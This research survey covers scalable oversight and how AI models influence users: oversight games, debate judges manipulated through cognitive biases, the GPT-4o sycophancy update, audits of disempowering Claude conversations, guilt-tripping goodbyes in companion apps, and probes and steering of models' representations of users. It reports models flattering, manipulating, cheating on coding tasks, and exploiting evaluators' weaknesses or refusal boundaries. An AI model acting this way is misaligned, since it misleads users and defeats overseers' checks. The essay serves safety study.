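An overseer with the same oversight score as the system it checks succeeds half the time. One 200 points behind succeeds 24% of the time, and one 400 points behind succeeds 9%. General ability does not translate directly into these scores, because a system may be too weak to play a game at all or so strong that further ability makes no difference. Engels and colleagues therefore measured the relationship between general ability and score separately for four games.

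They also considered chains of oversight, in which each system checks a somewhat stronger one. They estimated that, with a gap of 400 points in general ability, oversight would succeed 51.7% of the time in debate, 13.5% in Mafia (a game of hidden roles), 10.0% in a game about hidden backdoors in code and 9.4% in a game called Wargames. The rates fell further when the overseen systems were stronger.

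Debate did much better than the other games, perhaps because success in it depends less on general ability. But a 51.7% success rate still means failure almost half the time, and the estimates come from games, not from human evaluators checking real work. The gap between human judges and models would also keep growing as models improved, unless the help the judges received improved too.

### When both debaters know the judge's weaknesses

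The main objection to debate is that both sides may know how to exploit the judge. The winning argument could then be the one that exploits the judge's weaknesses best, whichever answer it supports. In a simple model, the side with the right answer wins with probability

σ(t + m₁ − m₂)

where σ is the logistic function, t is the advantage of having the truth on one's side, and m₁ and m₂ are how much the right and wrong sides gain from manipulation. If both sides manipulate equally well, these gains cancel and the truth still helps. If the wrong side gains more, perhaps because it can invent more appealing claims, it may win most of the time.

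In *AI Safety via Debate is Compromised by Cognitive Biases*, Liu, Rashkovan and colleagues (2026) measured what happens when only one side of a debate manipulates the judge. They had language models debate which of two suspects was guilty in short detective stories with known solutions. The researchers then rewrote one side's arguments to exploit a known bias, by adding professional jargon, logical fallacies or extra length, or by making early information dominate the judge's impression. The analysis included 369 people, who each judged one debate, in most cases a rewritten one, and earned a bonus if they identified the culprit.

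The rewriting shifted verdicts towards the manipulating side by 8.6 percentage points, with a 95% confidence interval of 2.9 to 14.2. In an otherwise even debate, the manipulating side would therefore win about 59% of the time. The estimated effects of the four methods ranged from 7.1 to 11.1 points, but the study was too small to show that any particular one worked. The judges in Carro's study were 57.6% accurate in the end, so an effect of 8.6 points could cancel the correct side's whole advantage there if only the wrong side manipulated. The two studies used different subjects and debaters, so this comparison is only rough.

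The experiment also left out rebuttal, the main defence that debate is supposed to provide. Liu and colleagues changed the manipulating side's arguments but kept the other side's turns unchanged, so the opponent never responded to the manipulation. An opponent who could see the new version might have pointed out the fallacy or translated the jargon. The researchers also kept only manipulated debates that had moved at least one of six AI judges in the intended direction, so the effect of an arbitrary piece of jargon is probably smaller than the one they measured. On the other hand, they told both sides to stick to the facts of the story, and a debater trained only to win might not.

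Even a capable opponent may not expose a hidden pattern. It may have learned to use the pattern without being able to describe it, like the model in the example with a hundred weak features. If it can describe the pattern, it still has to persuade the judge that a convincing argument was convincing for the wrong reason. Training rewards debaters for winning, so the opponent will expose the pattern only if that works better than using it. In the mathematics experiment, the critic learned to exploit the judge's preference for long answers because that was the easier way to win.

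Several judges may do better than one. Carro and colleagues found that combining human judges' votes, weighted by their confidence, raised accuracy from 45.8% to 65.3%. Letting people discuss the debate afterwards did not raise it further. Voting corrects mistakes that differ from judge to judge, but not those caused by a weakness that most judges share.

Irving and Amanda Askell answered the objection in *AI Safety Needs Social Scientists* (2019) by saying that how well debate works depends on facts about human reasoning, so researchers have to measure it on people. They proposed experiments in which people play both the debaters and the judge, so that researchers could test debate before AI systems could argue well enough. These experiments can show whether ordinary judges notice a fallacy once someone points it out, but human debaters can't use patterns that only a machine has found. Testing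 those patterns would require models trained for a long time against human verdicts, opponents that can reply to each manipulation, and questions whose answers the researchers know but the judges don't. Researchers would have to repeat the test as the models improved, because a judge who can resist one generation of debaters may not be able to resist the next.

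## Observations of assistants and companions in use

Researchers depend on developers' accounts of their own products and on records of conversations to learn what happens when millions of people talk to an assistant every day about their health, work and relationships. Experiments that last a few minutes can't show this. Much of the evidence in these accounts and records concerns emotion, because people bring personal problems to assistants and some apps sell companionship.

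### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

In April 2025, OpenAI updated GPT-4o, a model that ran in ChatGPT, and withdrew the update within days because it flattered users and agreed with them too readily. In *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, the company attributed this behavior to too much focus on short-term feedback. Later the same week, it described the training and testing in *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025).

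OpenAI trains its models on several reward signals at once, such as whether an answer is correct, helpful and safe, and whether users like it. The update added a signal based on ChatGPT's thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons, along with changes to memory and fresher data. OpenAI says that each change had looked beneficial on its own, but that together they weakened its main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy.

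Some invented numbers illustrate how harmless changes can combine in this way. Suppose flattery lowers an answer's score on the main signal by 0.3 and raises its score on user feedback by 0.5. If feedback has a share w of the total weight, flattery changes the reward by

0.5w − 0.3(1 − w)

This is positive only if w is above 0.375. Two changes might each add 0.2 to w. Engineers who tested them separately would find nothing wrong, because with either one alone, training would still discourage flattery. With both, w is 0.4 and training reinforces flattery.

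Before the release, OpenAI's automated tests generally looked good, but none of the tests it used to approve releases measured sycophancy. The company also gave the new version to a small number of users in an A/B test, and they seemed to like it. Some expert testers thought the model felt slightly off, and some were concerned about its tone and style. OpenAI released the update anyway because of the users' reactions.

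The update reached all users on Friday 25 April. OpenAI says the model flattered people, validated their doubts, fuelled anger and urged impulsive actions. By Sunday, OpenAI had decided that this behaviour was unacceptable. That night it changed the system prompt, the standing instructions the model receives with every conversation. On Monday it began restoring the previous version of the model, which took about a day.

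### Invisible or outweighed

Accounts differ on how clearly OpenAI's staff saw the problem. The Decoder, a technology news site, cites New York Times reporting that the team responsible for the model's tone had called this version too sycophantic, but managers approved it because users in the A/B test came back more often. OpenAI says that its hands-on testing did not explicitly flag sycophancy. In both accounts, experienced people sensed that something was wrong, but the company gave more weight to users' approval. OpenAI's published guidelines for its models already discouraged sycophancy, so the company had recognized it as a problem.

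The users who clicked the buttons were probably less able to notice the flattery. One compliment is easy to accept as deserved, and the excess becomes obvious only to someone who reads many answers or watches the model praise a terrible idea. We also know about this update because its flattery was crude enough to cause a public outcry. An update that influenced people just as much through wording nobody could describe might have passed the same tests and drawn no complaints.

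Withdrawing the April update didn't resolve every concern about ChatGPT. The Star's *What OpenAI did when ChatGPT users lost touch with reality* (2025), a reprinted New York Times investigation, reports that in March, a month before the release, OpenAI's leaders received a wave of puzzling emails from people who said ChatGPT understood them as no person ever had. The update therefore can't have caused all such intense reactions.

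### Conversations with Claude

*Who's in Charge?* (Sharma, McCain and colleagues, 2026) looked for disempowerment in 1.5 million consumer conversations with Anthropic's Claude from one week in December 2025. The paper defines a conversation as disempowering if it makes someone's beliefs less accurate, leads them to value judgements that don't reflect their own values, or leads them to act against those values. A transcript rarely shows what someone values or does next, so the researchers mainly measured the potential for these outcomes.

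Claude Haiku 4.5, a small model, first removed conversations in which the question hardly arose, such as most technical work. Claude Opus 4.5 then rated the rest as "none", "mild", "moderate" or "severe" for each kind of distortion. Anthropic gives the example of a user who fears that general symptoms mean a rare disease. If Claude points out that many conditions share those symptoms and recommends a doctor, the rating is "none". If it confirms the diagnosis without caveats, the rating is "severe". Opus also summarized the conversations, and software grouped similar summaries so the researchers could study patterns without reading anyone's private messages.

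| What Claude might distort | Severe potential | Signs that it happened | User ratings where potential was moderate or severe | User ratings where there were signs that it happened |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Beliefs about reality | 1 in 1,300 | 0.048% | Above average | Above average |
| Value judgements | 1 in 2,100 | None found | Above average | Below average |
| Actions | 1 in 6,000 | 0.018% | Above average | Below average |

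The ratings come from a separate sample of more than 500,000 conversations that users had marked with a thumbs-up or thumbs-down. Some of these conversations showed signs of distorted value judgements.

These rates are low, but at 100 million conversations a day, one in 1,300 would be about 76,000 conversations. Moderate or severe potential appeared in about 8% of conversations about relationships and lifestyle, but in under 1% of those about software.

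The classifier may have made many mistakes. Its ratings were within one level of human ratings more than 95% of the time, but on a four-level scale, a classifier that rated every conversation "mild" would be within one level of every human rating except "severe". Rare categories are especially easy to overcount. If Opus wrongly gave one ordinary conversation in 2,000 a severe rating for distorted beliefs, those errors would account for about two-thirds of the severe cases it reported. Sharma and colleagues say their figures are not precise estimates.

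In the summaries of the problem conversations, Claude most often distorted beliefs by agreeing emphatically with something the user already suspected. In one group, it treated technical glitches and chance meetings as proof that people were spying on the user. In others, it declared absent partners "toxic" or wrote romantic messages that users sent unchanged. Users generally asked for these answers, often several times, and seldom objected to them. Anthropic concludes that users gave up their judgement voluntarily and that Claude went along with it. Claude needed no more knowledge of psychology to do this than a flatterer has.

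The ratings matter more for oversight. People who had apparently adopted a false belief still liked the conversation, since they had no reason to think anything was wrong. This closely resembles false approval by an evaluator. The low ratings for distorted actions are less informative, because the researchers often identified those cases by the user's regret, and people who regret following advice will naturally rate it badly. After the GPT-4o incident, OpenAI planned to give long-term satisfaction more weight. That should help with messages people wish they hadn't sent, but it may do little about false beliefs they never give up.

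Sharma and colleagues also tested whether training would encourage disempowering answers. They wrote 360 prompts that invited such answers and generated 32 replies to each from Claude Sonnet 4.5. They then used a reward model trained to favour helpful, honest and harmless answers to select the best reply to each prompt. The selected replies were disempowering about as often as all the replies were. The reward model therefore didn't discourage disempowering answers, though it did less to encourage them than users' raw ratings might have done.

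### Companion apps and goodbyes

Unlike Claude, which mostly gave users what they asked for, companion apps sometimes work against what a user has just said they want. These apps offer friendship, romance or emotional support, and many earn more when people stay longer. *Emotional Manipulation by AI Companions* (De Freitas, Oğuz-Uğuralp and Kaan-Uğuralp, 2025) examines what happens when a user says goodbye.

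"Emotional Manipulation by AI Companions" audited six popular apps by having GPT-4o play the user. GPT-4o exchanged four pairs of messages with a companion, said goodbye and recorded the reply, 200 times for each app. Two of the researchers then classified the replies. Across five of the apps, 37.4% of replies used at least one manipulative tactic, with rates from 13.5% for Chai to 59.0% for PolyBuzz. The sixth, a wellbeing app called Flourish, used none, so a companion can be built without such replies. The paper's abstract describes the goodbyes as real, but they came from the simulated user.

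To measure the effect on people, De Freitas and colleagues had 1,161 adults chat with a GPT-4 companion for 15 minutes and then say goodbye. The companion gave one of six fixed replies. People could then leave or stay for up to ten more minutes. In another experiment, 1,137 people read a short exchange that ended with one of the same replies, except that the neutral one was slightly different, and rated how likely they would be to stop using the app.

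| Reply to the goodbye | Extra time (seconds) | Extra messages | Intention to quit (0–100) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neutral | 16 | 0.2 | 46 |
| Has "one more thing" to say | 98 | 3.6 | 43 |
| Grabs the user's arm (in words) | 63 | 1.6 | 74 |
| Complains of getting no answer | 55 | 1.5 | 60 |
| Asks if the user is leaving already | 43 | 1.0 | 48 |
| Says it exists only for the user | 42 | 0.9 | 70 |

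The paper reports that manipulative replies increased engagement by up to 14 times. The multiple is so large because hardly anyone wrote again after the neutral reply. The most effective manipulative reply added about 80 seconds and three or four short messages. It promised information and then withheld it, so many people asked what the companion wanted to say. A neutral reply that contained an ordinary question might also have kept some of them talking, but the researchers didn't test one.

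People's answers to a questionnaire suggested that curiosity kept them talking after the "one more thing" reply, and that anger explained some of the extra messages after all five manipulative replies. Enjoyment did not explain why they stayed. In the 250 continued conversations that the researchers read, 75% of users repeated that they wanted to leave, and many did so politely, even when the companion had just "grabbed" them.

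This is good evidence for the influence claim, but the companion didn't need a sophisticated model of human psychology. Everyone in the same group received the same sentence, and in a further experiment with 1,160 people, "one more thing" worked as well after five minutes of conversation as after fifteen.

Readers rated all five replies as more manipulative than the neutral one, and participants complained on Reddit that the companion was "clingy" and "possessive". De Freitas and colleagues worry that the "one more thing" reply may escape scrutiny because it didn't make people want to quit. But readers recognised it as manipulative, so they seem not to have minded it much.

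### Emotional dependence

People may depend on a chatbot for reasons that have little to do with its tactics. *How AI Companionship Develops* (2025) notes in its review of earlier work that people become attached to partners they see as safe and reliable. A companion chatbot is available all day at little or no cost and never seems annoyed. A system could have these attractions without any special insight into people.

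About one in 1,200 of the Claude conversations contained signs of severe attachment, and one in 2,500 contained signs of severe dependence, such as users feeling they could not get through the day without Claude. These rates can't show whether Claude caused the dependence, partly because lonely people may be more likely to use chatbots. In a study described in *AI Companions as Hyper Attachment and Caregiving Targets* (2026), 90% of students who used a companion chatbot were lonely, compared with 53% in similar student populations. The chatbot may have made some of these students lonelier, or it may have been one of the few comforts available to students who were already lonely.

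Random assignment removes this problem. *A Longitudinal Randomized Control Study of Companion Chatbot Use* (2025) assigned people to chat with Replika, a popular companion, or to play word games. The researchers predicted that the chatbot would not be more habit-forming than the games. *AI Companions as Hyper Attachment and Caregiving Targets* summarises what appears to be the same trial, which followed 183 people over 21 days. In the four weeks afterwards, the word games were more habit-forming than the companion.

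This is a useful check on claims that companions are inherently addictive, but it provides little evidence about rare cases. If one user in a thousand became severely dependent, there would be a 91% chance that a group of about 90 included none of them. People assigned to use a companion may also respond differently from people who look for one because they are lonely.

There isn't much evidence that long-term use helps people either. Sharma and colleagues cite two randomised trials from 2025, by Kirk and colleagues and by Luettgau and colleagues, which found no clear long-term benefit to psychological or social health. The title of Luettgau's paper states that people readily follow personal advice from AI but it doesn't improve their wellbeing.

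Dependence may also take a form that short experiments miss. *How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Extended Chatbot Use* (2025) notes that people who depend on Replika often see it as having needs and emotions that they must look after. A companion that says it exists only for its user appeals to this sense of responsibility. In De Freitas's experiment, guilt did not explain why people stayed in the conversation, but they had known the companion for only 15 minutes, and nobody has yet repeated the experiment with people who have talked to one for a year.

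### The model's part and the user's

Disempowerment potential became more common in the rated Claude conversations between late 2024 and late 2025, with a sharp rise around June. That was soon after Anthropic released new models, so it is tempting to blame them. But the overall rate is

Σ (share of conversations on a subject × rate for that subject)

and either part can change. Suppose the rate is 8% for personal subjects and 1% for everything else. If personal subjects grow from a tenth of conversations to a fifth, the overall rate rises from 1.7% to 2.4%, even though nobody has changed how they behave on any subject.

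Sharma and colleagues checked for this and found that the rates had also risen within the riskiest subjects. Something else must have changed, possibly the users. They might have grown more comfortable discussing their troubles, or better models might have left them with fewer ordinary failures to report, so troubled conversations made up more of the sample. The rise was also gradual, whereas a new model would probably cause a sudden jump.

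Researchers could learn more by giving several models the same user messages and comparing the replies. This works for a single reply, but in a long conversation each user message depends on the model's previous reply. If a user becomes convinced of a conspiracy over fifty messages, the user and the model have influenced each other throughout. Measuring how much the model contributed would require randomly assigning similar users to different models. The companion apps raise a similar difficulty because several host user-created characters. A character that refuses to let someone leave may reflect its creator's wishes as much as the company's interest in longer sessions. De Freitas and his co-authors don't know whether the tactics came from training, developers' instructions or something else.

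### Patterns that nobody listed

Records of conversations are also limited by what researchers think to look for. Sharma and his co-workers used Opus to search for distortions they had defined in advance, and the summaries covered only conversations that it had flagged. The classifier was meant to detect users who treated Claude as a master, but grouping the summaries unexpectedly revealed some users who made Claude call them "Master". The researchers could notice this because a model had described it, and an influence that no one could describe would not appear in a summary.

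The classifier, Opus, was itself a Claude model judging conversations with Claude models, so the audit was not fully independent. If Claude had learned to use wording that people find convincing for no good reason, that wording might well have swayed Opus's judgments too.

An A/B test can avoid this problem because it measures the total difference between two versions, even if no one can name the cause. OpenAI ran such a test on its GPT-4o update, but it measured whether people liked the model and how they used it, and sycophancy improves those measures. A developer could instead ask consenting users factual questions about subjects they had discussed with the assistant a week earlier, and count the wrong answers in each group. Detecting a rise of one percentage point might take 15,000 people per group, but ChatGPT had 500 million weekly users at the time of the update.

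## What interpretability finds about a model's picture of its user

A conversation transcript doesn't record what the assistant inferred about the user, and asking the assistant is unreliable. *Reading Between the Prompts* (2025), a study of how stereotypes affect chatbots' answers, notes earlier research in which models did not disclose that they tailored their answers to a user's apparent identity. Researchers with access to a model's activations can look there for its representation of the user.

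### Reading a property and changing it

A language model processes text in a series of layers, and at each layer every token has its own list of activations, usually several thousand numbers long. If h is one of these lists, a linear probe converts it into a probability that the user has some property, such as being anxious:

p = σ(w·h + b)

Here w·h is a weighted sum of the activations, b is a constant, and σ is again the logistic function. To find w and b, researchers label conversations as coming from anxious or calm users, record the activations, and adjust w and b until p is high for the anxious users and low for the calm ones. The language model doesn't change.

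Suppose a layer had only two activations, and training gave w = (2, −1) and b = −0.5. A user whose message produces h = (1.5, 0.5) gets a score of 3 − 0.5 − 0.5 = 2, so the estimated probability that the user is anxious is σ(2), or 0.88. A user with h = (0.2, 1) gets a score of −1.1, or a probability of 0.25. Anxiety corresponds to the direction w in the space of activations, not to either activation alone.

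An accurate probe shows that the activations contain the information, but the model may not use it. To test this, researchers add a multiple of w to the activations while the model runs and see whether its answer changes. Adding 0.6w to the calm user's activations moves them to (1.4, 0.4), which raises the probe's estimate from 0.25 to 0.87. This rise follows from the arithmetic alone, but if the later layers also produce a more reassuring answer to the same message, that is evidence that the model uses the information. Researchers usually compare the result with the effect of adding a random vector of the same length, because any large disturbance can change an answer.

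### A dashboard for users

Chen, Wu and colleagues (2024), in *Designing a Dashboard for Transparency and Control of Conversational AI*, applied both steps to Llama 2 Chat 13B, an open model from Meta. They had language models write 13,900 conversations in which the user played someone of a given age, gender, education or socioeconomic status. The probes for reading these attributes used activations from an added sentence such as "I think the age of this user is". The probes for control used activations from the end of the user's last message, where the model was about to answer a real request.

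To test the probes' directions, the researchers asked 30 questions for each attribute and generated two answers to each question, pushing the activations in layers 20 to 29 one way for one answer and the opposite way for the other. GPT-4 then tried to match each answer to the right kind of user. Guessing would have been right half the time.

| | Age | Gender | Education | Status |
|---|---|---|---|---|
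| Reading probes: accuracy | 98% | 94% | 96% | 97% |
| Reading probes: steering success | 90% | 80% | 87% | 93% |
| Control probes: accuracy | 96% | 91% | 93% | 95% |
| Control probes: steering success | 100% | 93% | 100% | 97% |

The control probes were slightly worse at reading the user's properties but better at steering the model's answers, so the direction that best reveals a property isn't necessarily the one that most affects the answer. In one surprising case, the model at first offered both direct and connecting flights to Hawaii, but after the researchers set the user's status to low, it claimed there were no direct flights.

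The steering results don't rule out that a direction learned from conversations with women may simply make the model write about feminine subjects in general, without representing anything about the user. That could explain a change in advice on hairstyles, but it is a less natural explanation for the missing flights.

Chen and colleagues then built a dashboard that displayed the four inferences beside the chat and let people change them. Nineteen participants used it while asking for advice on an outfit, a trip and an exercise plan. After six turns, the inferences about age, gender and education were right 78% of the time on average. All the participants had degrees and nearly all were between 18 and 64, so guessing "adult, university-educated woman" every time would have been more accurate, at about 86%.

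Participants wanted to see the inferences, rating this 6.1 out of 7 on average. Five found it uncomfortable and seven worried about privacy. Nearly half used the controls to find biased answers. One man had asked for a ten-day itinerary in the Maldives, and when he set his status to low, the model shortened the trip to eight days. A woman found that she got better answers when she told the system she was male.

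Ten participants linked their trust in the chatbot to the accuracy of its picture of them. This habit would be a weakness in an evaluator, because a system can be right about its reader and still be wrong about the medicines.

### What the words alone reveal

A probe may succeed because the property is obvious from the text, in which case its accuracy is little evidence that the model worked anything out. Garg (2026), in *How High Is 0.6?*, proposes comparing each probe with a floor, the accuracy that a simple classifier achieves from the input alone, and a ceiling, the best accuracy that the full input allows. The useful measure is then

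(probe − floor) / (ceiling − floor)

For Chen's conversations, a classifier that used only short sequences from the text was right 92–98% of the time. The reading probes were right 94–98% of the time, which is within the classifier's margin of error. Chen and colleagues had argued that the probes were picking up more than the raw text, because their accuracy generally rose in deeper layers. But a language model had written the users in these conversations to display the attribute being probed, so the text alone revealed it in most cases. Garg concludes that the accuracies can neither establish nor rule out a user representation. The steering results are separate evidence, which this objection does not undermine.

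Another of Garg's comparisons provides stronger evidence. Researchers had trained probes to detect true statements using comparisons of numbers, then tested them on translations between Spanish and English. The text classifier judged 49% of the new statements correctly, and the probes judged up to 97% correctly. The 97% result represents (0.97 − 0.49)/(1 − 0.49), or 94%, of the possible improvement over the classifier. The wording of the number comparisons didn't help with the translations, so the activations must have contained something more general.

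*They Infer What You Meant* (2026) uses a similar safeguard in studying users themselves. It uses messages with matched surface wording but different intentions, tests its probes on phrasings left out of training, and compares the probes with a classifier that ignores word order. It reports that models represent what a user meant more reliably than they act on it.

### Inferences from ordinary conversations

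In *User Model Extraction via Belief Self-Distillation*, Holmov, Huang and colleagues (2026) used about 58,000 existing texts rather than invented users. Of these, 27,000 were real conversations with chatbots and the rest were adversarial prompts. Nobody knew who the users were, so the researchers asked each model multiple-choice questions about the user and treated its answers as the labels. This works for studying a model's picture of its user, because a mistaken belief about someone can affect the model's response as much as a correct one.

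They then trained a small linear map to compress the activations at one layer into 128 numbers, and another to insert those numbers into a copy of the model that had not read the conversation. If the original model gave option i a probability b_i and the copy gave it c_i, training reduced the difference

Σ b_i log(b_i / c_i)

This is zero only when the two agree. The 128 numbers therefore had to contain the information the copy needed to answer questions about the user's gender, income, mood, intentions and nine other attributes.

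In Llama 3.1 8B, inserting a changed version of these numbers flipped the model's answers about the chosen attribute 78% of the time, compared with 21% for steering with the original activations and 13% for a random vector. But answers about the other attributes also flipped 37% of the time on average. Changing the model's estimate of someone's income could therefore also change its estimate of their education or politics, and we couldn't be sure which change had altered the advice.

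The study also gives a reason to doubt probes trained on artificial cues. Holmov and colleagues imitated the method of *Reading Between the Prompts* by adding a cue about the user to ordinary requests. Probes trained on these artificial requests scored 0.99 on similar requests but only 0.43 on natural conversations, on a scale where 1 is perfect and rare categories count as much as common ones. Probes trained on natural conversations scored 0.70 on natural conversations and 0.72 on the artificial requests. They had an advantage on natural conversations because they were trained on the same sort of labels that the test used. But they also worked fairly well on the artificial requests, while the probes trained on artificial requests worked poorly on natural conversations.

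What a model infers about the user may also affect its safety. Llama 3.1 refused 98% of a set of harmful requests, but only 62% after its representation of the user's intent was steered from "adversarial" towards "benign". Steering its representation of the user's gender had about as little effect as steering with a random vector. Holmov and colleagues conclude that refusal depends on the model's picture of the user. But the direction they steered along may instead represent how harmful the request is, since people with bad intentions mostly make harmful requests. They kept the wording of the requests fixed, but steering could still have changed the model's assessment of that wording.

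In *Locating and Controlling Implicit Personalization in Large Language Models*, Yan, Wu and Le (2026) generated pairs of dialogues that differed almost only in whether they hinted at the user's race, gender or age. Both dialogues in a pair covered the same topics and ended with a request for five films. In five models, they measured how much the hints changed the activations and the recommendations. Across 50 pairs, the correlation between the two changes was as high as 0.87, but this was the highest of dozens of results, some of which were close to zero. Hints that the user was Black or a child changed the recommendations in all five models, and the correlations for those hints were consistently positive.

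They also removed the direction d associated with a hint, where d has length 1, by subtracting its share of the activations:

h − (h·d)d

This could suppress the hint's influence, often more effectively than an instruction to ignore demographics. That instruction sometimes increased stereotyping. Whether the method worked without changing the influence of other hints depended heavily on the model and the attribute.

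A model may be able to tell who is evaluating it. Zhong, Raghunathan and colleagues report in *user awareness in frontier models* that some models can identify authors from their writing style, and that programs such as Claude Code put the user's email address where the model can read it. When the user appeared to be a well-known AI researcher, models including Claude Sonnet 5 could become less suspicious of potentially harmful requests and report less confidence about their own behaviour. The effects varied between models and individuals. A safety test run by a famous researcher may therefore not show how the model treats other users. This evidence comes from the models' behaviour rather than their activations.

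### Emotion concepts

Knowing how someone feels is more useful to a manipulator than knowing their age or gender. In *Emotion Concepts and their Function in a Large Language Model*, Sofroniew, Kauvar and colleagues (2026) looked for representations of emotions in Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5. They listed 171 emotion words and had the model write 1,200 short stories for each about a character feeling that emotion. To find the direction for an emotion, they took the average activation in its stories and subtracted the average across all the emotions. They then removed components that also varied in emotionally neutral text. Most of their results come from a layer about two-thirds of the way through the model. The researchers stress that finding such directions doesn't imply that the model feels anything.

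The directions responded to meaning as well as to emotional words. In one test, a user said they felt great after taking Tylenol, a painkiller, and asked for help getting more. When the researchers raised the dose from 1,000 to 8,000 milligrams, activation along the "terrified" direction increased in the later layers. The user had expressed no fear, so the direction apparently tracked the danger of the situation rather than the user's mood.

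The researchers also found that the model represented the two speakers' emotions separately. In dialogues where the speakers had different emotions, one set of directions represented the emotion of whoever was speaking, and another set, nearly at right angles to the first, represented the other speaker's. Both sets worked for any pair of characters, so the model seems to have no emotional representation reserved for its user.

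These representations mostly reflected the emotion relevant to the next few words. The researchers tried to find a more lasting one by training a probe on dialogues that included characters who hid their feelings. The probe identified the hidden emotion from 15 possibilities 76% of the time, compared with about 7% for guessing. But in ordinary documents, the passages that activated it most had little emotional content, and the researchers concluded that it had probably learned quirks of its training data. A model can still use earlier parts of a conversation, so the lack of a constant signal doesn't mean that information about the user's feelings is lost.

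Steering showed that the directions affect behaviour. In one example, a user believed that their paintings predicted disasters. Claude normally replied that people remember the coincidences and forget the misses. With the "loving" direction added, it told the user not to fear their gift. Adding "happy" or "calm" also increased sycophancy. Subtracting any of the three reduced it but made the model harsher.

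Such influences may not show in the text. When the researchers gave Claude programming tasks that it could not honestly complete, it cheated about 5% of the time with the "desperate" direction strongly suppressed and about 70% with it strongly increased. In one example with the direction increased, the model's writing showed no clear sign of desperation, but a probe could have detected it.

Other studies have found similar directions. *Emotions Where Art Thou* (2025) reports that its emotion probes carried over well between datasets and that steering worked across languages, which would be unlikely if the directions represented only particular words. In *Latent Structure of Affective Representations in Large Language Models* (2026), three raters who did not know the steering settings agreed that pushing activations towards joy or anger changed the tone as intended, but pushing towards anger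 also made the text incoherent.

### Signs of sycophancy and persuasion

Researchers have also trained probes to detect what a model is doing to its user. A sycophancy probe must distinguish sycophancy from genuine agreement, because the user may be right. In *Probing and Steering for Safety-Relevant Behaviours in Large Language Models* (2026), 29% of the training examples labelled as not sycophantic were genuine agreements, so the probe had to combine the model's answer with whether the user's claim was true. The probe worked best at the 19th of 32 layers, where a sycophantic answer had a 94% chance of scoring higher than a non-sycophantic one. Steering used much earlier layers, from the 6th to the 10th.

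By the same measure, the best probe scored 97.6% on familiar material and 87.9% on mathematics, which was not in its training data. If scores for honest and sycophantic answers follow bell curves of equal width, a probe set to flag 10% of honest answers would catch about 94% of sycophantic ones on familiar material but only about 65% on mathematics. If one mathematics answer in 20 were sycophantic, about three-quarters of the mathematics answers it flagged would be honest.

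Sycophancy may not be a single property. *Dissociating the Internal Representations of Sycophancy in LLMs* (2026) trained separate probes for agreeing with false facts and agreeing with opinions, and found that steering each separately worked better than treating them as one. *Sycophancy Hides Linearly in the Attention Heads* (2026) trained probes on individual attention heads, the components within each layer that move information between tokens, and then steered along the directions it found.

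Probes can track persuasion over a whole conversation. *How Do LLMs Persuade?* (2025) trained probes on activations from Llama 3.2 3B, a small model, and found that they did at least as well as asking a language model to analyse the conversation. They also ran much faster, so a developer could check far more conversations. But like the sabotage probe that Wen and colleagues tried, these probes may miss behaviour that differs from their training examples.

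### Properties that nobody has labelled

Researchers have to name a property before they can train a probe for it, so they can miss other differences between users. In the example with two activations, the anxiety probe gives 0.88 to users at both (1.5, 0.5) and (2.5, 2.5), because the difference between them, (1, 2), is perpendicular to w. If this difference recorded how readily a person accepts an argument that begins with a concession, the model could use it to choose its wording for each user, but the probe would still give both the same anxiety score.

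A real model has far more room for such differences. Reading the 13 attributes that Holmov and colleagues chose requires at most 31 directions, while a layer of Llama 3.1 8B has 4,096 dimensions. Most of the rest presumably concern grammar, the subject of the conversation and everything else a model needs to write a reply, so the unread space is not evidence that the model has undiscovered beliefs about the user's psychology, but the probes can't rule them out. Holmov and colleagues acknowledge that their method captures only the beliefs they chose to ask about.

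The labels also affect what researchers think they have found. Sofroniew and colleagues found that their emotion directions varied mainly in how pleasant and how intense the emotions were, much as psychologists describe human feelings. This did not surprise them, and they expected a simple analysis of the same stories to show something similar. Because they had started with English words for emotions, the result is weak evidence that the model has no other way to divide up feelings. *Gotta Catch them all* (2026) organises its study of sycophancy around HEXACO, a standard set of six personality traits, which it uses as convenient coordinates without claiming that they are basic units of the model's psychology.

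There are already signs that models categorise people differently than psychologists do. Holmov and colleagues chose hostility, bad intentions, distrust of AI and intolerance of its errors as four separate attributes. In the models' activations, the directions for these attributes were almost the same, about 24 degrees apart on average. A psychologist would distinguish a sceptical user from a malicious one, but these models apparently treated the four attributes as largely one. Researchers noticed this only because they had a name for each attribute. If a model instead split anxiety into two kinds that called for different persuasion, a single anxiety probe would blend them.

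An unnamed trait could even make a probe for anxiety look successful. If anxious people also tended to have the trait, the probe's direction would partly capture it, and steering along that direction would change the model's representation of both. Researchers would then attribute the expected change in the model's answer to anxiety. Matching anxious and calm users on the trait would reveal the mistake, but researchers can't do that for a trait they haven't thought of.

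Researchers can use a probe to show that a model tracks a user's anxiety because people can already tell which users are anxious. They couldn't label examples of a trait that psychology has not identified, but they could label outcomes. They could give evaluators questions with known answers, record which wrong answers the evaluators approved, and train a probe to predict those approvals from the model's activations, all without a theory of why the evaluators erred. If the probe predicted false approvals better than the text alone did, researchers would have a warning signal, though it might reflect only how difficult the question was. They would still need to work out what the probe was detecting, perhaps with methods that need no labels, such as the written descriptions of activations reported on the Transformer Circuits Thread.

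## Explaining concepts that people do not have

Even if a probe could predict which wrong answers evaluators would approve, people might have no word for what it was detecting. Researchers would need an explanation that people could understand. If the explanation came from a system that is good at convincing people, researchers couldn't trust it just because it sounded right.

### Readable at first, then alien

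*Chris Olah's views on AGI safety* (Hubinger, 2019) describes a conjecture about how readable models will be as they improve. Olah then led a team at OpenAI that studied the inner workings of neural networks, and Hubinger stressed that the post was his own interpretation of Olah's beliefs. Very simple models are easy to read. In a linear regression, for example, each coefficient gives the weight of one input. Olah thought larger models are harder to read because they lack the capacity to represent the concepts they need, so they rely on confused ones that only roughly match anything real. He thought still more powerful models have clearer concepts, and he had found the image classifier InceptionV1 easier to interpret than the weaker AlexNet. He expected concepts to keep getting clearer until models reached about human ability, after which they would stay clear but become increasingly alien.

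This is a guess based largely on experience with image classifiers. It also treats ability as a single quantity, but a model can be worse than people at one subject and better at another. If models become better than people at predicting human judgement before they surpass us generally, their concepts of psychology could become alien while we can still understand the rest of their thinking. Hubinger was more hopeful than Olah about the later stage because he thought an overseer with AI assistance might still understand models that an unaided person could not, though the overseer would then have to trust the assistant.

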